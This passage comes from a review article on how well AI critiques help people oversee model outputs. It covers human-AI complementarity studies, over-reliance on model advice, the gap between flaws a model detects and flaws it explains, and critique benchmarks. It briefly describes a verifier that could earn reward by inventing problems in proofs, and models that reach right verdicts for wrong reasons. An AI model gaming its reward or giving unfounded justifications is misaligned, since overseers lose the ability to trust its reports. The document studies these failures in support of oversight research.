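| Accepts 90% of true critiques and 30% of false ones | 63 | 21 | 84 |

Only the last judge achieves complementarity. A judge who accepts 90% of the true critiques must reject more than 12 of the 30 false ones to do better than without a critic. The third judge does worse than both the critic and the unaided judge, yet recognises 13 more real flaws than without the critic. Counting only the flaws found would make this look like an improvement. The judge's own ability also matters, since a judge who was right only 60% of the time unaided would do better by accepting every critique.

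*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how well physicians judged when to rely on a model, using its answers to medical questions rather than critiques. When physicians were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. When physicians thought a cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct answers more often (77%, up from 34%) but kept their own correct answers less often (35%, down from 92%). The physicians decided for themselves whether a source was supportive, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

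### When deferring to the model works better

A person can improve with a model's help and still do worse than the model. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The model answered three of the four questions correctly, and participants knew that it was usually right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they questioned the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answers.

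Bowman and colleagues found in an earlier experiment that people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suspected that people had answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy lets a person and a model together outperform either alone without anyone catching the model's mistakes, but it stops working once the model knows everything the person does. In their study, published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues cautioned that their own negative results covered only simple methods and were little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

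Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warned that raters might always defer to an assistant that "spoon-fed" them a persuasive explanation. Bridgers and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested which parts of an assistant's output make raters defer. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported the claims, and gave a verdict. When it judged a claim false, its explanation was in effect a critique.

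The assistant's verdicts were right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. Bridgers and colleagues therefore studied how to help people with these harder sentences, comparing ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no assistance, and the other nine saw different parts or arrangements of the assistant's output.

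When the assistant was right, raters who saw the evidence, the explanation and the verdict were right about 85% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When the assistant was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the assistant was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. Unassisted raters scored 61.5% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Evidence alone was the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. This is a problem for critiques, because a critique has to claim that something is wrong and can't just present evidence.

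Bridgers and colleagues then used the assistant's verdicts where it was confident and gave the other sentences to raters with the evidence. Accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help and 87.7% for the assistant alone. Practice may explain some of the gain over unassisted rating, since the unassisted ratings were collected earlier. In a later round with more experienced raters, the combined accuracy was 90.3% without assistance. By then the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing raters the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

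Complementarity was harder to achieve on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues combined human and model answers to questions on topics including general knowledge, long documents and deception. The combination was right 69.3% of the time, against 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even always choosing the correct answer when the two differed would have gained little. On questions where the model was unsure, showing people its two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on a test set of 122. People improved by 17.4 points where the model was right, but did not improve significantly where it was wrong.

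Experts may be better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 expert players worked with AI agents in a question-answering game, and the teams beat both the players alone and the agents alone. The players missed 3.7% of their opportunities to use a correct suggestion and followed a misleading one in 1.5% of cases.

### Opposing arguments and second opinions

Showing people arguments on both sides can reduce over-reliance. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of cases when one model argued for an answer, and in 12% when two models debated. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one advocate. A single advocate tended to make them more confident whether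 or not they were correct.

Debate does better in these comparisons partly because the single advocate is assigned a side at random, so people who trust it are often misled. A model that chooses its own answer is usually a better guide. Recchia and colleagues found that reading arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. In the Google DeepMind experiment, raters who saw opposing explanations did not over-rely on the assistant, but they didn't benefit from it either. Opposing arguments may just make people more cautious about everything a model tells them.

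Wen and colleagues tested critiques more directly in their study of recursive critiquing. Annotators judged pairs of model-written answers to exam questions, either with or without a model's critiques of them. With critiques, accuracy rose from 53% to 56% on a small model's mathematics answers, from 69% to 70% on a larger model's, and from 59% to 67% on the small model's answers to English questions. These gains amount to two, one and five questions out of 64. The annotators also judged more accurately than the model did on the same kind of material, a sign that people and models can complement each other. Adding another layer of critiques lowered the annotators' accuracy by two to five points in all three cases.

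### Better judgements or more edits

Those studies scored judgements against known answers, whereas the largest trial of AI feedback to human reviewers mainly measured edits to their reviews. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference where several researchers review each submitted paper. The system criticised reviews for vague complaints, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. They designed it to improve the reviewers' existing points, not to suggest new flaws in the paper.

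About half of the 44,831 reviews were randomly selected for feedback, which reviewers could ignore. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Being selected for feedback made a review about 14 words longer on average. Two researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which and preferred the revision in 89 of 100 cases, but this sample included only reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions.

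The trial provides good evidence that the feedback caused edits, and some evidence that the edits made reviews clearer. It doesn't show that reviewers judged the papers more accurately. Average changes in their scores did not differ significantly between the two groups, and neither did the papers' acceptance rates. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. According to the feedback, the paper already reported results for Llama 2, so the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. That counts as adopting the suggestion, but the new question may not be a better criticism.

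*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers from the same conference. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to evaluate the paper. This resistance could protect them from false criticism but also lead them to reject true criticism.

Agreement among reviewers is also a poor measure of accuracy. In a small trial reported by *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are not enough to determine whether the critique made the paper's quality clearer or anchored its readers to the same view.

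*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found a similar bias towards a model's suggestions among 410 people labelling texts. Those who saw the suggestions moved their labels towards them and felt more confident, but did not work faster. Using these labels to evaluate models inflated the models' scores, for some labels by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers could likewise overestimate a critic's accuracy if they measured it by how often readers agreed with the critic.

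### When people write the critiques

People can also act as critics while a model does the rewriting. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model drafted detailed video captions, trained annotators critiqued them, and the model used the critiques to revise its captions. If the new caption was still wrong, the annotator revised the critique. Each new caption gave annotators immediate evidence of whether their critique was good enough for the model to act on.

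Cen and colleagues wanted critiques to be accurate, complete and constructive, meaning that they also explained how to fix the error. For example, "the man is wearing black, not white" is constructive, while "the man is not wearing white" leaves the model to guess the colour. To test these qualities, they had another model damage the human critiques in one way at a time, then trained a captioning model on each version. They scored its captions by their overlap with reference captions, and also tested whether it could tell a corrected caption from the original draft:

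| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Corrected caption identified |
|---|---|---|
| Original human critiques | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| Without the fix | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| With a necessary correction missing | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| With a false claim | 12.1 | 47.1% |

Random guessing would identify the corrected caption half the time. False claims did the most damage, perhaps because training on a critique means accepting it, errors included, with no judge to filter them out. These results measure the trained model, not human judgement.

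### What a critic leaves out

A critic can also mislead people by missing a flaw, because readers may assume that any passage it doesn't comment on is fine. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that an AI adviser's errors are largely unrelated to lapses in human attention, so even an imperfect adviser should make a system safer. The argument holds only if people keep looking for problems the adviser has missed.

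Tufano and colleagues provide evidence that people may not find more problems when they start from an automated review. In their study, 29 developers wrote 72 reviews of short programs containing planted problems. Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the problems, and the automated reviews identified 42% on average. If the developers' misses had been unrelated to the automated reviewer's, the two together would have found about 71%. But developers who started from an automated review also found a median of 50%. Across all their reviews, they commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for developers working alone.

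However, the automated comments did not seem to reassure the developers. Their average confidence was 3.7 out of 5 with the comments and 3.5 without them, which was not a significant difference. They also didn't finish sooner, which suggests that checking the comments took time they could have spent searching elsewhere. With only 24 reviews in each condition, the study could have missed a modest effect.

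*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) gives more direct evidence of reduced effort. In its fact-checking experiment, people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, even though they generally gave the predictions too little weight. The effect may be weaker when a critic finds no problems, because that is a less explicit signal than a confident prediction. To measure it, researchers could give people a flawed answer and tell only some of them that a critic had found no problems. In the developers' experiment, one automated review reported no issues in a program with four planted ones, but too few developers saw it to reveal an effect.

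Tufano and colleagues recommend showing developers an automated review only after they have inspected the code themselves. The ICLR system similarly sent feedback about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review. This order should stop the model's comments from influencing the first search for problems, although reviewers could still over-rely on them when they revise their work.

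## The gap between the flaws a model detects and the flaws it can explain

A model's critique can leave out a flaw because the model didn't detect it, or because the model detected it but didn't put it into words. In the second case, the model contains information that people need but don't receive. Saunders and colleagues devised a way to measure this loss and found that their models were better at recognising flawed summaries than at explaining what was wrong with them.

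### Three abilities on one scale

The method compares three abilities of the same model: generating an answer (G), discriminating between good and bad answers (D), and critiquing an answer in words that a person can check (C). Because these abilities produce different outputs (a text, a score and a comment), the researchers compare them by the quality of the answer each one leads to. For G, they take the average quality of a single answer. For D, the model writes two answers to the same question, and they keep the one that the discriminator scores as less likely to be flawed. For C, the model also writes a critique of each answer, a person judges how severe each criticised flaw is, and they keep the answer with the less severe flaw. An invalid critique counts as the least severe.

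Suppose a model writes two summaries of a detective story, and one of them names the wrong murderer. The discriminator gives the good summary a 30% chance of being flawed and the bad one 80%, so D picks the good one. The critic correctly writes that the good summary omits a minor character. It also writes that the bad summary never mentions the victim, but this is false, so the person rejects that critique. C therefore picks the bad summary, even though the same model had scored it as probably flawed.

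Suppose that over 100 such pairs, D picks the better answer 80 times and C picks it 70 times. The researchers calculate a win rate by comparing each chosen answer with an ordinary sample from the model. If we draw that sample at random from the same pair, half the comparisons are between the chosen answer and itself, and each of these counts as half a win. D's win rate is then ½ × 50% + ½ × 80% = 65%, and C's is 60%. G's is always 50%. The gap is 15 points from G to D, 10 from G to C, and 5 from C to D.

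Even a perfect chooser would reach only ½ × 50% + ½ × 100% = 75%. Saunders and colleagues give the general limit as 1 − 1/(2N) for a choice among N answers. The limit would fall to two thirds against a fresh third answer, because each of the three answers is equally likely to be the best.

A discriminator tested on answers to a mix of questions can score well by recognising which questions are hard, without detecting anything wrong in a particular answer. Having it choose between answers to the same question avoids this problem.

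### What each gap would mean

If D is above G, a model can improve its output by writing several answers and keeping the one it scores highest. If C is above G, people who read the critiques can pick better answers than the model gives on average. If C were below G, training on people's judgements could go wrong even with critiques to help them. The model would sometimes write a good answer but be unable to explain what was wrong with a worse one, so people would not penalise the worse one.

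The gap between D and C matters most for oversight, because it measures how much the model can recognise but can't, or doesn't, explain to a person. If the gap closed, the model could tell people what was wrong with every answer it scored as poor. Saunders and colleagues thought closing it would plausibly be a substantial step towards solving the technical problem of alignment.

Even if the discriminator is better than the critic, developers who train on its scores risk reproducing errors in the human labels it learned from. If nobody knows about a common security vulnerability, the labels will mark vulnerable code as safe, and the discriminator will learn to do the same. A critic might still point out the vulnerability, because a person could confirm it once they saw it. So on tasks that people can't label correctly, C could end up above D. The experiments could not test this, since they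 had to treat some set of labels as correct.

### Results on summaries and puzzles

Besides summaries, Saunders and colleagues used artificial tasks on which a program could check answers and critiques. In 3-SAT, for example, the model has to set each variable to true or false to satisfy every clause in a list. RACE consists of multiple-choice questions about a text.

| Task | What a critique has to name | Result |
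|---|---|---|
| Summaries | A flaw in the summary | D above C |
| 3-SAT | A clause that the answer fails to satisfy | D above C |
| Addition of six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | C above D |
| RACE | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | C above D |

Both D and C were above G, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. On summaries, D and C both improved with model size, but C stayed below D by about the same amount. The gap between D and C may have shrunk with size on most of the artificial tasks, but it grew on RACE.

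C can beat D because it includes a check from outside the model. In the addition task, the critic can guess which digit is wrong, and the program rejects the guess if it is mistaken, while the discriminator has no such check. The researchers expected this advantage to be small for very large models, which should learn to check simple critiques themselves, but they also considered it a real benefit of involving a person.

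Some of the gap on summaries may come from the writing-style cues mentioned earlier rather than from flaws the model detects but can't explain. The model wrote the answers in this test, but it had learned by imitating contractors, so its answers could still contain those cues. A discriminator that relies on them has no flaw to report. People also supplied the final ratings, and they miss many flaws.

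The basic measurement allowed only one critique per answer, which could understate the critic's ability. Showing people eight critiques of each answer led to better choices, but these still fell short of the discriminator's. In another test, the model had to pick an honest summary over a deliberately misleading one. Its helpfulness score for the best of N critiques picked the honest summary more accurately as N grew, but the accuracy levelled off below that of its direct score for whether the answer was flawed. The researchers suspected that the helpfulness score favoured nitpicks over severe flaws.

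### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Later work studied generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers and then choose the better one. With only two options, a model can easily reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared such critiques with human critiques of the same answers. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The mismatch was rare on mathematics problems, because it is hard to reach a correct number by invalid reasoning. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since a sound criticism could count as flawed if the human annotator didn't mention it.

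*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of 19 models. Each model listed its reasons for a verdict, and even the best recovered only about 40% of the reasons that people had given. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the better response, and o3 pointed out that the other one broke the limit and left out the product's name. But o3-mini gave none of the four human reasons, and instead praised the better response for its emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" label.

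Training can widen this gap. In an experiment in *R-Align* (2026), rewarding a model only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts based on bad reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. As a result, the model reached correct verdicts for good reasons less often than before.

Training can also improve the explanations without changing the accuracy of the scores. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to describe the problems in a mathematical proof and score it. They realised that the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the problems. They therefore trained another model to check whether the reported problems existed and justified the score, and included its judgement in the verifier's reward. This model's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose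 from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores did not change. The ratings may be too high, because the same model's judgement was part of the reward. Still, the result suggests that part of the gap between D and C comes from what developers reward, and that they can reduce it by changing the reward.

### When checking is easier for the same model

The gap from G to D has received a more general treatment. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap for a generator f and a verifier g as

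gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f),

where J is the average quality of the answers. Best-of-2 is one way of filtering. Another is to draw many answers and discard those that the verifier scores below a threshold. The relative gap divides the improvement by the room that was left for it. If 60% of a model's answers to a question are right before filtering and 70% after, the gap is 10 points and the relative gap is 10/40, or 25%.

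Song and colleagues measured how much a model's accuracy improves when it verifies and filters its own answers, an improvement they call the gap. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing. With a method that asked the model to reason before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining. On trivia, there was almost no gap at any size. A 72-billion-parameter model answered 41% of the questions correctly, and filtering added less than one percentage point. The researchers think this is because a model can't check an answer against a fact it never learned.

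Checking a completed Sudoku grid is far easier than solving one, so the complexity argument for critiques predicts a large gap. The 72-billion-parameter model improved from 9% to 26%, but smaller models of the same family did not improve at all. Even an easy check doesn't help a model that can't carry it out reliably. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a comparable limit on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. A small model could improve itself on puzzles with two or three people, but its self-generated feedback was not good enough for it to progress to puzzles with six to eight.

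There is also a computational reason to expect a gap in language models. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) points out that finding a model's most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, while calculating the probability of a given response is easy. A model may therefore rank a response above anything it would normally write, which helps only if the responses it ranks highly are good.

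These accounts show when a model's critiques could help. They are unlikely to help if the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. But a large gap shows only that the model's scores contain useful information, and a person can't tell from a score which part of an answer to check.

### Reading errors from hidden states

The scores discussed so far come from a model's output. Researchers have also searched its hidden states, the arrays of numbers it computes while processing text, for information about errors. They train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is correct. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

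In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), probes worked best on the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one small model, a probe scored 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored at most 0.74 and 0.60. But probes trained on one task did not transfer to tasks that needed different skills, which is evidence against a single internal signal for wrong answers.

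*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. The model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its hidden states clearly beats every method that uses only its output probabilities. Across three models, the hidden-state method had an average advantage of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, this method, a trained probe, ranked the correct answer first although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This seems hard to reconcile with the missing gap on trivia, unless the model has the knowledge but doesn't reveal it when asked for a verdict.

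The evidence in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, is more ambiguous. When asked to check its own answers, Gemma 3 27B endorsed 68% of the wrong ones. A probe on the hidden states just after a wrong answer could predict whether the model would flag it, with an AUROC of 0.958, against 0.715 for the best prediction from outputs. But because the probe predicts the model's later verdict, this result doesn't show that the model had detected the errors it endorsed. Predicting which corrections would succeed was much harder, with an AUROC of 0.614 from hidden states and 0.475 from outputs.

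Several papers from late 2026 find that hidden states add little once the comparison with outputs is fair. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested a simple probe on 12 models and three knowledge benchmarks, and it did worse than the best output-based method in all 36 cases. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the probe did better for 11 of the 12 models. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to output signals raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.060. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states improved on features of the prompt by about three percentage points or less. The paper's explanation is that whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and a model need not represent it.

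Question difficulty explains some of the disagreement. According to *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states early in the reasoning add little information across questions once difficulty is accounted for, but they still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which is the comparison best-of-2 makes. Hidden states probably contain some information about errors that models don't express, but the amount varies greatly by model and task, and the early results were on the high side.

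### Flaws that resist explanation

Saunders and colleagues thought that flaws a model can detect but not explain might be a core difficulty of alignment. People can tell a cat from a dog, or a false smile from a real one, without being able to say how. If a model judges an answer by thousands of weak statistical cues, there may be no short critique that accurately reflects that judgement and that a person can check.

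Some flaws that a model detects can't be explained, but a low score without a good critique doesn't show that a flaw is one of them. The critic may have had too few attempts, or its training may have rewarded only the verdict, and developers can change both. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) suggests that wording alone is rarely the obstacle. Across seven models, larger size and further training made answers more accurate but didn't make the justifications better at helping raters spot wrong answers. Rephrasing the justifications didn't help either, but adding relevant outside information did.

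When a model really can't explain a flaw, people can still use its score to decide which answers to examine more closely and to avoid assuming that an answer without a critique is sound. They would then have to find the flaw themselves, and if they found nothing, they couldn't tell whether they had missed a subtle error or the writer's style had caused a false alarm.

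## Benchmarks of critique ability across model sizes and subjects

Researchers compare critics on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of answers whose flaws they already know. The results are hard to compare because "critique ability" can mean at least six different skills:

| Skill | Usual score | How a critic could score well without being useful |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an answer is right | Accuracy or F1 of the verdicts | It reaches the right verdict for a bad reason, or calls nearly everything wrong |
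| Locating the first error | How often the critic names the same step as an expert | It picks the right step but misunderstands the mistake |
| Explaining the error | How often the explanation matches an expert's, or a rating out of 10 | It lists many possible errors, and one happens to match |
| Comparing two answers | How often the critic picks the better one | It notices a flaw only because the other answer lacks it |
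| Correcting the answer | Accuracy of the corrected answers | It ignores the old answer and solves the problem again |
| Judging another critique | Correlation with human ratings | It ranks critiques correctly but rates them all too highly, so bad ones pass |

F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For verdicts, precision and recall apply to whole answers rather than to single claims. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) used F1, which combines the two, on a set of answers of which 51.6% were wrong. A critic that called every answer wrong would have a precision of 51.6% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of about 68%. When the prompt included worked examples, only GPT-4 beat that score.

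As in the tests of generative reward models, a correct verdict is weak evidence of a good critique. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people rate critiques from the same benchmark. The verdict was correct in 79% of the critiques rated good and 86% of those rated poor, so selecting critiques with correct verdicts would not have raised the share of good ones.

Tang and colleagues proposed scoring a critique by the correction it produces. The critic reads a solution, criticises it and writes a new one, and only the new answer is scored. The team adjusted the prompt and checked the outputs to stop critics from simply solving the problem again, although doing so would often have earned a higher score. GPT-4o solved 94.9% of the grade-school mathematics problems on its own, but only 84.6% when it had to criticise and correct a given solution. The correction score therefore depends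 not only on how well the critic criticises, but also on how well it solves problems and how easily a wrong solution misleads it.

Most benchmarks also prompt the model to look for flaws. In *RPCBench* (2026) and *MMPCBench* (2026), the model receives a flawed request and has to object without being told to. Seven recent models in *RPCBench*, including GPT-5.5, noticed only 54% to 60% of the false premises in requests for recommendations, although they located the problem well once they noticed it. In *MMPCBench*, which includes images, models raised no objection to about two thirds of the flawed inputs. These tests concern requests rather than answers, but they suggest that models that score well on critique benchmarks may not critique as well when nobody asks them to.

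### Larger critics and harder answers

As models grow, they become better critics, but their answers also become harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues measured both effects in 2022 with five models of different ability. The share of summaries in which people found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest. Even when people had found a flaw, the models wrote helpful critiques less often if a larger model had written the summary. Larger models still wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often than smaller models did, because their ability to criticise had improved faster than their summaries had become harder to criticise.

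This pattern would help oversight if it continued, but Saunders and colleagues had "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend". It was less clear on their artificial puzzles, and they didn't know whether it would hold if models were trained with reinforcement learning to produce both the answers and the critiques. Because people again decided which summaries had flaws, the test could also miss mistakes that people can't recognise.

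Later work supports both parts of the result. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that critics scored lower on better answers. People classed 48% of the errors in the best answers as subtle, compared with 9% in the worst. Larger critics also did better. Tang and colleagues trained self-evolving critics with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Accuracy after correction rose with size from 41.7% to 51.2% and then 58.3%, while F1 for identifying errors rose from 12.5% to 29.9% and then 45.1%. Neither study repeated the 2022 comparison, in which each model criticised its own increasingly good answers.

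A critic's size alone is a poor guide to its ability. Training can partly substitute for size, as it did for CriticGPT. In *DeepCritic* (2025), training raised the F1 of a 7-billion-parameter critic from 34.1 to 63.5. Differences between model families can also outweigh differences in size, as *MMPCBench* found for flawed requests.

### The benchmarks of 2023 and 2024

Two benchmarks share the name CriticBench. Luo, Lin and colleagues introduced the earlier one in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023), building it from 3,000 answers to questions on mathematics, code and common misconceptions. They chose the answers from 780,000 candidates, favouring convincing wrong answers, such as the wrong answer a model gave most often.

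In one example, Heather buys two $4 packs of four razors with a buy-one-get-one-free offer and a $2 coupon. The answer charges her for both packs and gets 75 cents a razor. The critic points out that the second pack is free, so she pays $2 for eight razors, or 25 cents each. Luo and colleagues scored only the critic's verdict that the answer was wrong, not its explanation. On mathematics and misconceptions, the small and medium-sized models they tested did little better than guessing. On code, even the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 judged only 54% of answers correctly.

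The other CriticBench, by Lin and colleagues, tests 17 models on about 3,800 answers from 15 datasets. GPT-4 reached an F1 of 86% at critique with worked examples, against 60% for GPT-3.5. Correcting the answers was harder. Originally, 48.4% of the answers were right, and 11 of the 15 models that attempted corrections lowered that figure. GPT-4 raised it to 70.0%, but would have reached 74.3% by answering the questions from scratch.

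Lan and colleagues tested 35 models on nine tasks, including translation, chat, summaries, mathematics and code. They covered four of the six skills directly: assessing one answer, comparing two, correcting an answer, and judging another critique. GPT-4 rated written critiques from 1 to 10 by comparing them with a reference critique that counted as an 8. For critiques of single answers, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.66 with the references and 0.47 without them. The critics most often failed by overlooking errors.

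GPT-4 scored 7.8, almost as high as the references, but its score may be inflated. GPT-4 did the grading, and it also wrote the first drafts of the references, which people then revised.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old. Later benchmarks put more weight on finding the actual mistake. In *ProcessBench* (2024), for example, a critic has to name the earliest wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. *CodeCriticBench* (2025) covers programs and answers to questions about code, and uses detailed checklists to assess critiques.

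### Naming the actual error

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collected long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones. A model first judged whether a solution was correct, then identified any error. Its verdicts and explanations were scored separately, and another model checked whether the first model's explanation matched the expert's.

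The table gives the best score by any of the models, which date from 2024 and 2025, and the score of human experts where there was one:

| Material | Best F1 for verdicts | Errors correctly explained by the best model | Errors correctly explained by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 94% | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science | 80% | 69% | – |
| University-level mathematics | 87% | 87% | – |
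| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 97% | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that are right about the program for wrong reasons | – | 40% | 26% |

The last two rows show how well a model judges another critic. The best model almost always recognised whether an argument had reached the right conclusion about a program. But when a correct conclusion rested on faulty reasoning, it identified the mistake only 40% of the time. This is a serious weakness if one model is meant to check another's critiques.

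The low expert scores don't necessarily mean that models are better critics than specialists. The medical figure comes from a single clinician, and programmers often disagreed about what was wrong with an argument. The location of the first error can also be ambiguous. Even when OpenAI's o3 was given both the correct and the flawed version of a solution, it agreed with the writer about the first error 78.5% of the time in science and 90.5% in mathematics.

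A model could score well on judging whether solutions were correct and still write poor critiques. On the science questions, GPT-4o judged correctness about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but was worse at explaining the errors.

### Choosing between two research designs

Research is harder to mark than an exam because two sound experiments can differ in many ways and neither has to be perfect. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) avoids this problem by pairing each proposal for a machine-learning experiment with a damaged copy. A model sees both versions and has to choose the sounder one. The benchmark contains 1,858 such pairs, drawn from 981 papers that leading conferences selected for talks or special mention between 2024 and 2026.

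To make a pair, a language model first listed the facts of one experiment, marking anything the paper did not state, and wrote a proposal from the list. It then planned a flaw and added it to a copy of the proposal. Models then checked whether the original matched the paper, whether the edit would change the experiment, whether a reader could detect the flaw without the paper, and whether the wording revealed the edit. A typical proposal had about 1,050 words, and the median edit changed 2% of the text.

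In a practice example for human reviewers, the settings in the flawed design are adjusted on the test set, which makes the reported accuracy too high. The designs also differ in a phrase about following "established best practices", which sounds rigorous but changes nothing. About a fifth of the flaws in the benchmark are confounded comparisons, in which something else changes along with the method under test, so it's unclear which change affected the result.

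Ebadian and colleagues showed each model every pair in both orders and gave full credit only if it chose the original both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined 7.8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest, or 73.5% if the declined pairs count as errors.

Many models chose differently when the two designs were shown in the opposite order. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 66% of the time when each order was counted separately, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs. On nearly half the pairs, it was right in one order and wrong in the other. Models whose choices depended on the order were usually right when they read the sound design first.

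These one-sided successes were rarely lucky guesses. When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its reasoning there correctly explained the planted flaw 92% of the time, according to another model that checked it. In the other order, models sometimes excused the same flaw. For example, one model called leaving certain failures out of a success rate "a red flag", then praised the same choice when the order of the designs was swapped. In the earlier experiments on summaries, models could detect flaws without explaining them, whereas here they could explain a flaw in one order and still prefer the flawed design in the other.

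The models often mistook detail or common practice for rigour. One accepted a design that leaked information into the experiment because the design disclosed the leak. On a harder set of 896 pairs, two of the models were more accurate when told that one design contained a planted flaw, and more accurate still when told the type of flaw, but a reviewer of a real proposal wouldn't have that information.

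Every model also did worse, by 4 to 19 percentage points, when it rated each proposal separately from 0 to 100 instead of comparing the two directly. Opus 5 gave the original the higher average rating in 68.8% of 1,000 pairs, with ties counted as half; guessing would give 50%. Rating proposals separately is closer to how a critic would work in practice, since a researcher usually wants to know whether one plan is sound.

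People with graduate-level training reviewed 210 pairs, including many that strong models had failed. Ebadian and colleagues adjusted for this selection and estimated that 86% of the benchmark's pairs were valid (95% interval: 81% to 91%). Among reviewed pairs that three strong models had all missed, only 66% were valid. Reviewers often considered the altered design a reasonable alternative, so some of the models' apparent errors may be defensible.

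The scores could also be too low because the researchers removed pairs that some models solved in both orders, which made the benchmark harder. But they considered the results optimistic for real oversight, where a proposal may have several interacting weaknesses and no sound version to compare it with.

### Mathematics, code, writing and research

Scores from different benchmarks can't reliably rank subjects by how well models critique work in them, because the answers and scoring rules differ. Flaws in writing and research are also more open to dispute than flaws in mathematics and code.

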